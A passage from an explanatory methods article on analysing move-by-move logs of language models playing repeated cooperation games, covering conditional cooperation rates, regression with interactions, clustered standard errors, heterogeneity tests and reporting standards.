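The mix of partners is therefore the more likely cause. GPT-4o-mini played against language models in about 66 per cent of its games in the three-model tournament and 16 per cent in the earlier one. In the earlier tournament, it often played against programs such as grim trigger, which never forgives, and Prober, which defects for good if its partner retaliates against an early test. When GPT-4o-mini resumed cooperating with such a partner, the result was another CD after a long run of defections. A CD in a game against another language model was more likely to interrupt a cooperative history. GPT-4o-mini had access to the history of each game, but a fingerprint treats both cases as the same state.

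Payne and Alloui-Cros published move-by-move logs, so an analyst could test this by calculating P(C|CD) separately for each partner. If GPT-4o-mini's P(C|CD) against the random player was the same in both tournaments, the change in the overall figure came from its other partners.

The reversal is also evidence against reading the earlier figures as a fixed attitude to inequality. A player that dislikes being ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, may cooperate more after exploiting its partner than after being exploited. The response of +0.18 fits this pattern, but −0.15 does not. A stable preference about payoffs should not change sign when only the partners change, unless the model's predictions of their behavior changed too.

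### Opening moves, misreadings and older models

GPT-4o-mini had a cooperation rate of 95.7 per cent in two tournaments, but the rate reflected different behaviour in each. In one, games had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round and lasted 1.3 rounds on average. About three quarters of all moves were therefore first moves, and the rate mainly reflected GPT-4o-mini's tendency to start by cooperating. In the three-model tournament, it mainly reflected the model's tendency to keep cooperating after both players had cooperated.

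P(C|CD), the probability of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and its opponent defected, was 0.167 in the first case and 0.473 in the second. The first figure comes from only six decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that GPT-4o-mini retaliated five times in the 75 per cent tournament, so it cooperated once. With so few decisions, the true value could be anywhere from below 0.01 to 0.64, a range that includes 0.473. The log contains no decisions after rounds in which the model defected (DC or DD), because it never defected first and no game continued after it retaliated.

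Gemini's rate of 2.2 per cent in the same tournament consisted entirely of opening moves. It defected after every outcome, including mutual cooperation.

Some published figures conflict. The text gives GPT-4o-mini's forgiveness after CD in the 10 per cent tournament as 16.5 per cent, but the table gives 0.155. The table is probably right, because a later passage also uses 15.5 per cent. The text also reports the five retaliations as out of 194 decisions, which would make the cooperation rate 97.4 per cent. The reported rate of 95.7 per cent implies about 116 decisions, and the population table supports the smaller number, since it implies about 123. Neither error changes the main comparison.

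A model may also be responding to a history that differs from the one in the log. In one game, GPT-4o-mini cooperated right after the random player defected, but wrote in its explanation that both players had cooperated throughout. The move counts as forgiveness in a fingerprint, though the model may have misread the history. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe such errors as rare, but a few could matter in a state with only 70 decisions.

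All five models in these tournaments are small or old by current standards. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* applies a similar evolutionary design to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rare states have little effect on the average cooperation rate of any model, and more reliable cooperation would make those states rarer.

Another way to read such logs is to match whole games to known strategies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) label each move with the outcome of the previous round and pass the sequence to a classifier. They trained the classifier on simulated games played by four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. In some of those games, 5 per cent of moves were random errors. A classifier can use the order of moves,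 which a fingerprint discards. It cannot make up for states missing from the log, because three of the four strategies play identically as long as both players cooperate. Only win-stay lose-shift ever rewards defection, and only after it has defected itself. A model that plays reverse tit-for-tat therefore fits none of the four and can at best show up as a low-confidence match. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues set low-confidence matches aside for separate study.

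### People and models on a network

A network game produces more varied states, because each player has several neighbours and some of them usually defect. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier human experiment with language models as the players. They used a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours on average, and a heterogeneous network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

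In each round, a player chose green (cooperate) or brown (defect), and the choice applied to all its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing. Two defectors also got nothing. A player facing a defector therefore got nothing with either colour, whereas in the standard prisoner's dilemma it would do better by defecting. The prompt described only the previous round, so the models had much less history to respond to than in the tournaments.

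The researchers first compared nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation rates differed widely, and Llama 4 (the version with 16 experts) came closest to the human average. The researchers used this model for the rest of the study and ran each network in two conditions, one with fixed neighbours and one in which the network was rewired every round.

They then calculated the probability that a player cooperated, given the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. They did this separately for players who had themselves just cooperated and those who had just defected. The last two columns of the table show the average absolute gap between the model's probabilities and the human ones.

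| Network | Human cooperation rate | Llama 4 cooperation rate | Gap after own cooperation | Gap after own defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Lattice, rewired | 29.2% | 23.8% | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Heterogeneous, rewired | 32.2% | 36.1% | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The cooperation rates differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, while the conditional probabilities after a cooperative move differ by 20 to 39 points. The larger gap has less effect on the rate because Llama 4 cooperated in only about a quarter to a third of its moves, so most of its decisions followed its own defections. Choosing the model by its average also did not ensure that its responses would match.

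On the fixed lattice, as the share of cooperating neighbours rose, Llama 4's probability of cooperating after a defection moved in the opposite direction to the human players'. This is the clearest case in these records of similar averages with opposite responses. The average gap after a defection is 0.22, smaller than the gap after cooperation, so one could not have told from the size of the error that the direction was wrong. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the simulation 20 times and got consistent curves, so the reversal is unlikely to come from one unusual run.

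The human curve averages over people who may follow different rules. On the fixed lattice, individual cooperation rates varied more among people (standard deviation 0.170) than among copies of Llama 4 (0.069). A mix of conditional cooperators and people who nearly always defect can produce a curve that none of them follows. To test whether a lack of variety explained the mismatch, the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the models with players that chose at random. The gap on the fixed lattice fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after cooperation and from 0.22 to 0.17 after defection, but the slope after defection stayed inverted. Random players add only one kind of variety, so a mixture of different models or instructions might match the human curve more closely.

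### Responses to a partner's last move in CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records newer models playing more kinds of game. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the player who names the lower price earns a bonus. Each model made 8,586 decisions across all settings.

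In two of the settings, the models could respond to earlier moves. Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done to others. Tewolde and colleagues calculated how often each model chose each action, given its co-player's action in the previous round.

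Under reputation, every model defected against 80 to 100 per cent of co-players that had defected in the round before. This is evidence against the idea that language models commonly respond to defection in opposite ways, at least when they are prompted to maximise their own points, as they were here. But the co-player had usually defected against somebody else, so the result is only an indirect measure of the response to provocation.

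The models also cooperated less with co-players that had cooperated in the previous round than with co-players that had no history. A co-player has no history only in the first round, so this also compares the first round with later ones. The models may have been punishing cooperation, or their cooperation may have declined over time for reasons unrelated to what the co-player did. Comparing cooperative and uncooperative co-players within the same round would help separate these explanations.

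These frequencies are grouped by the co-player's last move but not the model's own, so they combine CC with DC and CD with DD. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this could hide a contrast like the one Pal and colleagues found between GPT-5 and Llama, which appeared only after the model itself had defected.

CoopEval's answer format partly makes up for small samples. Each model gave a percentage for each action, and the program drew the move at random from those percentages. An answer of 60 per cent for cooperating estimates a conditional probability from a single decision, whereas a recorded move is only a C or a D. An analyst who keeps the percentages can learn more from a state that occurs a few dozen times, provided that the model would choose with the same frequencies if it had to pick a move itself.

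## How to break down an evaluation log

### What to record for each decision

To work out how an agent responds to its partner, an evaluator needs a log that records the situation at each decision as well as the choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings, because summary statistics are not enough on their own. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, so it has no list of fields for repeated games. The table below lists fields for a log with one row per decision.

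| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Run and game | An identifier for each, and the seat the model filled |
| Seed | The random seeds for the model, the partner and the length of the game |
| Model | Exact version, provider, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Prompt | Full wording, language, persona and the number of past rounds shown |
| Game and payoffs | The payoffs exactly as the prompt gave them |
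| Partner | The script or model, and any moves set at random |
| Round | The round number |
| Ending | What the prompt said about the length of the game |
| Last moves | The agent's and then the partner's |
| Points gap | The agent's total minus the partner's before the move, and whether the prompt gave the totals |
| Choice | The move and the full reply |
| Parsing fallback | Whether the program failed to read the reply, and what it entered instead |

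The exact prompt matters because small changes can have large effects. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changing a persona from plain prose to a bullet list with the same meaning lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate in two-player games by 76 percentage points. The same change moved DeepSeek-V3.2's rate by about 1 point.

The log also needs to include the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied every payoff by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged, and Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 percentage points more as a "cooperative" persona than as a "selfish" one when some payoffs were above 1, but 22 points less when none were. Without the payoffs, an analyst would average these opposite effects. The Arabic and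 Chinese prompts also described the payoffs as penalties while telling the model to maximise a reward, so an analyst needs the full wording to interpret differences between languages.

A parsing fallback is the move a program enters when it cannot read the model's reply. In the same experiments, the program retried twice and then entered a defection, which the researchers allowed in at most 2 per cent of decisions. At that rate, fallbacks can lower the pooled cooperation rate by no more than 2 points, but they can distort the rate after a rare state much more. If 50 of 1,000 decisions follow CD and all 20 fallbacks are among them, they can lower the measured P(C|CD) by up to 40 points, and unreadable replies would look like retaliation.

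The points gap is useful only if the model can correctly report the score. Fontana and colleagues tested this by asking models about the rules, past moves and current totals during games. Llama 2 did much worse on questions about totals when it had to add up the points itself than when the prompt stated them.

### Splitting 400 decisions by state

Suppose an evaluator has a log of 400 decisions for each of three agents, with 100 decisions in each of the four states and no opening moves. The agents play tit-for-tat, reverse tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, but each deviates from its strategy 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each agent cooperated.

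| Agent | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with errors | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 200 |
| Reverse tit-for-tat with errors | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 200 |
| Win-stay lose-shift with errors | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 200 |

All three agents have a pooled cooperation rate of 50 per cent. The evaluator could begin by splitting the log by the partner's last move.

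| Agent | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with errors | 180 of 200 (90%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Reverse tit-for-tat with errors | 20 of 200 (10%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Win-stay lose-shift with errors | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Splitting the log by the partner's last move distinguishes tit-for-tat from its reverse, but win-stay lose-shift still looks like an agent choosing at random. Splitting by the agent's own last move instead gives a cooperation rate of 50 per cent in both halves for all three agents. Only splitting by both moves shows that win-stay lose-shift follows a rule.

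*Payoff scaling* summarises the four probabilities as an average and three contrasts. Each contrast is the average rate in two states minus the average rate in the other two.

| Contrast | Calculation | Tit-for-tat | Reverse | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | CC and DC, minus CD and DD | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Persistence | CC and CD, minus DC and DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching | CC and DD, minus CD and DC | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |

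Reciprocity is the response to provocation with the sign reversed, if the agent's two possible last moves (cooperate and defect) are weighted equally. Persistence is the agent's tendency to repeat its last move. In the *Payoff scaling* games, all five models showed more persistence than reciprocity. Reciprocity was positive for four models and negative for Qwen3-235B, so Qwen cooperated more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

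Subtracting P(C|DC) from P(C|CD) gives persistence minus reciprocity, although analysts sometimes use the result to measure reciprocity. The tournament comparison of cooperation after DC and after CD has the same problem. In the three-model tournament, GPT-4o-mini had a persistence of 0.49 and a reciprocity of 0.34, so its P(C|CD) was 0.15 higher than its P(C|DC). The model tended to follow its partner's moves, but it had a stronger tendency to repeat its own, so its higher cooperation after being exploited (CD) is not evidence that it rewarded exploitation.

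### Splitting by partner, round and points gap

The next step is to compare decisions made in the same state with different partners. For an agent that responds only to the last round, P(C|CD) should be the same with every partner, apart from sampling error. Suppose the tit-for-tat agent made 50 of its 100 decisions after CD with a random partner and 50 with grim trigger, and all 10 of its cooperative moves were with the random partner. Cooperation rates of 20 per cent with the random partner and 0 per cent with grim trigger would suggest that the agent also used earlier rounds or something else in the prompt.

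The evaluator should then separate the first, middle and last rounds. The first round needs its own rate, and so does the last if the prompt announced the length of the game, as GPT-5's defections in the tenth round showed. If the prompt did not announce the length, comparing early and late rounds is more useful for finding gradual changes. Either comparison should stay within one state, since defections by either player may be more common late in a game.

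The final split is by whether the agent was ahead, level or behind in points. Used alone, this split can make a response to provocation look like a response to inequality, because an agent is more often behind when its partner has just defected. The table compares a retaliator that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 10 per cent after its partner defects with an inequality-averse agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time when ahead and 10 per cent when behind. It shows how often each agent cooperated, excluding decisions at level scores.

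| State | Decisions ahead | Decisions behind | Retaliator, ahead | Retaliator, behind | Inequality-averse, ahead | Inequality-averse, behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| CD | 20 | 80 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| DC | 80 | 20 | 72 | 18 | 72 | 2 |
| DD | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 5 |

Each agent cooperated in 200 of its 400 decisions. If the evaluator splits the log only by whether the agent is ahead or behind, the retaliator seems to respond to inequality, cooperating 62 per cent of the time when ahead and 38 per cent when behind. If the evaluator splits it only by the partner's last move, the inequality-averse agent seems to retaliate, cooperating 62 per cent of the time after cooperation and 38 per cent after defection.

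Grouping decisions by the last two moves and the points gap together removes both false effects. For any given pair of moves, the retaliator cooperates at the same rate whether it is ahead or behind, while the inequality-averse agent's rate depends only on whether it is ahead or behind. Decisions made when scores are level are also useful, because any reaction to the partner's last move must then have a cause other than the gap.

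Delayed punishment can still look like a response to inequality, as it could in Claude's and GPT-5's two-round answers. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can give one player a head start of a random number of points and state it in the prompt. This changes the gap in points without changing anyone's past moves.

### Standardised rates

A standardised rate is an agent's cooperation rate recalculated with chosen state frequencies, which are the same for every agent:

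standardised rate = w(CC) × P(C|CC) + w(CD) × P(C|CD) + w(DC) × P(C|DC) + w(DD) × P(C|DD)

The weights add up to 1. Standardising prevents Simpson reversals but not cancellation. For example, with equal weights, all three agents in the 400-decision example have a standardised rate of 0.5.

Different weights can change which agents look alike. With a weight of 0.7 on CC and 0.1 on each other state, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift both score 0.74 and reverse tit-for-tat scores 0.26. The evaluator should publish the weights and have a reason for them. Equal weights count every state the same, as a questionnaire would, while weights based on the average state frequencies across all the agents reflect the games they played. If the evaluator knows roughly how often the agent will meet each state in use, those frequencies are better still. But the weighted score doesn't forecast the agent's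 cooperation rate, because in real play the agent's own moves would affect the frequencies.

A rare state can make the standardised rate imprecise. If a state has a weight of 0.25 but only 10 decisions, split evenly between cooperation and defection, that state alone adds a margin of about 8 points either way. If the agent never reached the state, the standardised rate has no single value. The evaluator can calculate it with the missing state's cooperation probability set to 0, then to 1, and report the range, which is 25 points wide for a weight of 0.25.

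### Logistic regression with interactions

Splitting the log by many fields produces tables too large to read. Logistic regression handles several fields at once by modelling the log-odds of cooperation, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of cooperating to the probability of defecting. A cooperation rate of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 90 per cent about +2.2, and 10 per cent about −2.2.

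For the four states, the model is

log-odds = a + b × partner + c × own + d × partner × own

where *partner* is 1 if the partner last cooperated and 0 if it defected, and *own* records the agent's last move in the same way. The last term is an interaction, which allows the response to the partner to depend on the agent's own move. Applied to the 400-decision logs, the regression gives these coefficients:

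| Coefficient | Tit-for-tat | Reverse | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (log-odds after DD) | −2.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| *b* (partner cooperated) | +4.4 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| *c* (agent cooperated) | 0 | 0 | −4.4 |
| *d* (interaction) | 0 | 0 | +8.8 |

Without the interaction, the regression would give win-stay lose-shift a coefficient of zero for both moves and predict 50 per cent cooperation in every state. Once the interaction is included, *b* describes only how the agent responds after its own defection. Reverse tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift have the same *b*, so an analyst could not tell them apart from *b* alone.

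To compare two models, the analyst adds a term for the model and interactions between that term and the other three. The interactions show whether the models respond differently to the same situation. The analyst can add the partner, round and points gap to the regression in the same way.

The method has trouble with agents that always make the same choice in a given state. If an agent cooperated every time after mutual cooperation (CC), as language models often do, its log-odds of cooperating in that state are infinite, and ordinary software returns a huge coefficient with a huge standard error. The analyst can use a penalised regression, which limits the size of the coefficients, or report the raw counts for that state.

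### Errors clustered by game

Ordinary standard errors assume that the decisions are independent. Moves in the same game are not, because they share a history, and a single early defection can affect all of them. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of decisions per game and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same game. If 400 decisions come from 40 games of 10 decisions each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The log then has as much information as 143 independent decisions, and the margin of error for a cooperation rate of 50% grows from 5 percentage points to 8.

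Clustering usually matters less within a state, because each game contributes fewer decisions. If the 100 decisions after CD are spread over all 40 games, the design effect for the same ρ is only 1.3. But decisions after DD often come from a few games in which cooperation broke down, so their number can overstate how much independent evidence they provide.

Ignoring clusters can make standard errors much too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites work by Miller in which clustered standard errors were sometimes more than three times as large as ordinary ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

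An analyst can correct for this by clustering the regression's standard errors by game, or by resampling whole games. *Payoff scaling* drew games at random with replacement until it had a new log of the same size, recalculated the result, and repeated this 1,500 times. It used the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. It kept both seats of each game together because two copies of a model that play each other are not independent. If one run contains several connected games, the run should be the cluster.

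Both corrections need enough clusters. *GYROval* gives a minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5 per cent false positive rate actually have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. For a fixed number of decisions, many short games therefore give more reliable tests than a few long ones, but they cannot show how an agent behaves late in a long game.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces an alternative called a generalised linear mixed model. Applied to game logs, this kind of model could estimate a baseline level of cooperation for each game and how much those baselines vary. NIST tested the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found it measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. The benchmarks measured accuracy, not cooperation, but related observations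 pose the same problem in both cases.

Cells with few decisions need a different confidence interval. If an agent cooperated in none of 10 decisions, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, but an exact interval extends to 31 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred observations. For clustered data, it describes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own rate.

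### Testing for opposite effects

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test is a common way to compare two groups while controlling for a third variable. Here the groups would be two agents and the variable would be the state. For each state, the test takes the number of times the first agent cooperated and subtracts the number expected if both agents cooperated at the same rate there. It then adds up these differences.

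The test gives no evidence of a difference between tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat, even though they behave in opposite ways. After the partner cooperated, tit-for-tat cooperated 180 times and reverse tit-for-tat 20 times. The expected number is 100 each, so the difference for tit-for-tat is +80. After the partner defected, the difference is −80, so the two differences sum to zero. *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the documentation for the statistical software SAS, warns that the test has low power when groups show associations in opposite directions.

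A test of heterogeneity instead checks whether the difference between the agents is the same in every state. The Breslow-Day test does this by comparing odds ratios. After cooperation, tit-for-tat's odds of cooperating are 9 to 1 and the reverse agent's are 1 to 9, which gives an odds ratio of 81. After defection, the odds ratio is 1/81. The Breslow-Day statistic for these counts is 512, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

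The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test can detect that one agent is consistently more cooperative, even when unequal state frequencies hide this in the pooled rate. The heterogeneity test detects opposite responses that cancel out, but it can miss a reversal caused by unequal state frequencies. In a Simpson's paradox example from Washington University in St. Louis' *Example of Mantel-Haenzel strata test* (2010), the Breslow-Day test for heterogeneity was not significant, even with every count multiplied by 10.

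A significant heterogeneity result does not prove that two agents respond in opposite directions, because one may cooperate more than the other in every state, but by a larger margin in some. Odds ratios can also differ between states when the gaps in percentage points are equal. The odds ratio is about 3.4 for rates of 95 and 85 per cent, but about 1.6 for rates of 35 and 25 per cent. The evaluator still has to report the difference in each state, with its direction and margin of error.

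According to SAS, the Breslow-Day test needs a fairly large sample in every state, with at least 80 per cent of the expected counts above 5. Zelen's exact test is an alternative for small samples. Both tests assume that decisions are independent, so for a log of repeated games, a regression with standard errors clustered by game is a safer way to test the interaction between model and state.

### How many decisions are enough

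The table gives 95 per cent margins of error, in percentage points either way, for cooperation rates near one half. It assumes independent decisions.

| Decisions in each cell | One cooperation rate | Difference between two cells | Difference between two models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 400 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

A response to provocation is a difference between two cells, so comparing the responses of two models involves four. The margins of error therefore grow quickly, and an evaluator needs more decisions to show that two models respond differently than to estimate their cooperation rates. The margins are smaller for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. With 50 decisions and a rate of 90 per cent, the margin is about 8 points.

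An evaluator will still miss an effect as large as the margin about half the time. An effect about 1.4 times the margin gives an 80 per cent chance of detection. With 50 decisions in each of two cells, that is a difference of 28 percentage points.

How large the log needs to be depends on its rarest states. If a state makes up 5 per cent of decisions, a log of 1,000 decisions will contain 50 in that state on average, but the chance of getting at least 50 is only about even. With 1,200 decisions, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Getting an average of 400 decisions in the state would take a log of 8,000.

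Even a large experiment can have too few observations of some outcomes. *Payoff scaling* covers 250 combinations of model, language and payoff scale, each with 720 decisions after the opening round. It estimates conditional probabilities only for combinations in which each previous outcome occurred at least 30 times, which excludes 38 of the 250.

### Randomised and replayed histories

Even with more decisions, those made after a defection may come from different kinds of games than those made after cooperation, because the agent's own play partly determines which states it meets.

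For example, suppose a model plays 20 ten-round games against a partner that plays tit-for-tat. The model always cooperates in 10 games and always defects in the other 10, so it never responds to its partner. After the first round, it makes 100 decisions following the partner's cooperation and cooperates in 90 of them. It makes 80 following the partner's defection and cooperates in none. The measured response to provocation is −0.9, close to that of perfect tit-for-tat, because the partner defected only in the games where the model was already defecting.

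An experimenter can prevent this by choosing some of the partner's moves at random. If a coin flip decides whether the partner cooperates or defects in round five, the games with a defection in that round will have the same earlier history on average as those without one. The model in the example would then cooperate in round six in about half of the games, whichever way the coin landed, and the false response would disappear. The log must record which moves were random and with what probability, so that the analyst can use only those rounds for the comparison.

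Replaying a history gives even more control. The experimenter copies a recorded game, changes one of the partner's moves in the copy, and asks the model for its next move several times in each version. This is like asking for a choice in every state, but with a full history from a real game. All models can face the same histories, which allows a paired comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Wang showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

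Changing the partner's last move from cooperation to defection in a round where the agent cooperated lowers the agent's score by 3 points and raises the partner's by 2, so the totals in the prompt must change to match. Giving the agent a 5-point head start in the altered version would keep the gap between their scores constant, so that only the provocation differs.

Changing the last move is usually best, because changing an early one may leave both players' later moves making no sense as replies. If the experimenter changes the agent's own move to reach a missing state, earlier reasoning in the prompt may contradict the new move. The experimenter can remove the reasoning from both versions of the prompt, but the model may behave differently without it.

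### Longer memory

Agents that look back more than one round need more detailed splits. Two rounds of history give sixteen cells, so a log of 400 decisions would average only 25 per cell, and each cell's cooperation rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Most evaluators will do better to add one feature of the history at a time.

A useful first step is to split the log by whether the partner also defected two rounds ago. If a tit-for-two-tats player meets first and second defections equally often after its own cooperation, its P(C|CD) is 50 per cent overall, but 100 per cent after a first defection and 0 per cent after a second. The evaluator needs to look back only as many rounds as the prompt shows, because the model cannot use earlier play unless it receives some other record of it.

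### Mixtures of strategies across runs

Averaging over runs can hide opposite strategies even when the cooperation rate is split by both players' previous moves. If a model plays tit-for-tat with errors in half of its runs and the reverse strategy in the other half, and the four states occur equally often in every run, its average cooperation rate is 50% in each state, as if it chose at random. Calculating the rates separately for each run reveals the mixture if the runs are long enough.

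When runs are short, an analyst can combine them using strategy frequency estimation, which the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. It estimates what share of runs follow each strategy on a list. As *Playing Against the Machine* explains, the method treats the data as a mixture of these strategies and allows for errors in carrying them out. It works in four steps:

1. The analyst lists the candidate strategies.
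2. For each run, the analyst works out what each strategy would have done and counts the matching moves.
3. If β is the probability of making the move a strategy prescribes, a run with *m* matches and *e* mismatches has a likelihood of β^*m* × (1 − β)^*e* under that strategy.
4. A program finds the value of β and the shares of the strategies that make the whole set of runs most likely.

For example, a run of ten moves might match tit-for-tat on nine moves and always-cooperate on six. If β is 0.9, the run is 729 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always-cooperate.

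*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) tested the method on simulated players with known strategies. In one treatment with 32 players, the true shares of four strategies were 18.8, 28.1, 37.5 and 15.6 per cent, and the average estimates were within half a percentage point of each. Individual estimates can be less accurate, and in another treatment those for one strategy had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The researchers also found a problem in one treatment when players made many errors.

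Like the classifier trained on four strategies, this method can find only the strategies on its list. Fontana and colleagues used those most common among people, which did not include reverse tit-for-tat. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model rewards defection has to add that strategy to the list.

Short games also limit what any method can identify. *Payoff scaling* matched ten-round games to four standard strategies, using a classifier when no strategy fitted exactly. About 95 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly match any of the four. The paper therefore claims only that the models' play resembled these strategies, not that the models were following them.

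### Deciding on the splits in advance

An evaluator who tries enough splits will find a difference by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. Each split also leaves fewer decisions to compare. Four states, three positions, three parts of the game and four partners make 144 cells, so 400 decisions would leave an average of fewer than three in each.

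Before collecting the data, the evaluator should choose a few splits, the main comparison, and the smallest difference that would matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers such preregistration best practice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* proposes that researchers also state which changes to the prompt or design they will test, and what result would mean the claim still holds. The evaluator can still explore other splits, but should label them as exploratory and test any interesting findings on new games.

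If the plan includes several tests, the evaluator should correct for their number. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at a level of 0.05, each of 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.0025. In a public model comparison reanalysed with *evalci*, a third of the gaps between models in neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

*A Calibrated Instrument* also describes comparing two samples from the same model as a check. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between them, its margins of error are too small. To claim that two models respond alike, the evaluator needs the whole interval for their difference to lie within a limit fixed in advance, such as 10 points. A non-significant result from a small log is not enough to support that claim.

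### A minimum reporting table

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing models with people look at average behaviour, variation between individuals and decision rules. An evaluator comparing models with each other needs the same three levels. The table lists the minimum to publish for each model.

| Item | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Model version and settings, full prompt, payoffs, partners, and what the model knew about the ending |
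| Size of the log | Numbers of runs, games and decisions |
| Pooled rate | Cooperative moves divided by all moves, with an interval clustered by game |
| Opening move | Cooperative moves and total openings |
| Four states | For each state, the number of decisions, the number of cooperative moves and an interval |
| Response to provocation | One value after the agent's own cooperation and one after its own defection |
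| Response to inequality | Rates when ahead, level and behind within each state, or a statement that the log has too few decisions |
| Standardised rate | The rate, the weights and any missing states |
| Partners and rounds | Rates by state for each partner, and for the first, middle and last rounds |
| Variation between runs | The spread of each run's cooperation rate and response to provocation |
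| Parsing fallbacks | The number in each state and the move the program entered |
| Planned analysis | Splits and tests chosen in advance, with exploratory ones marked |
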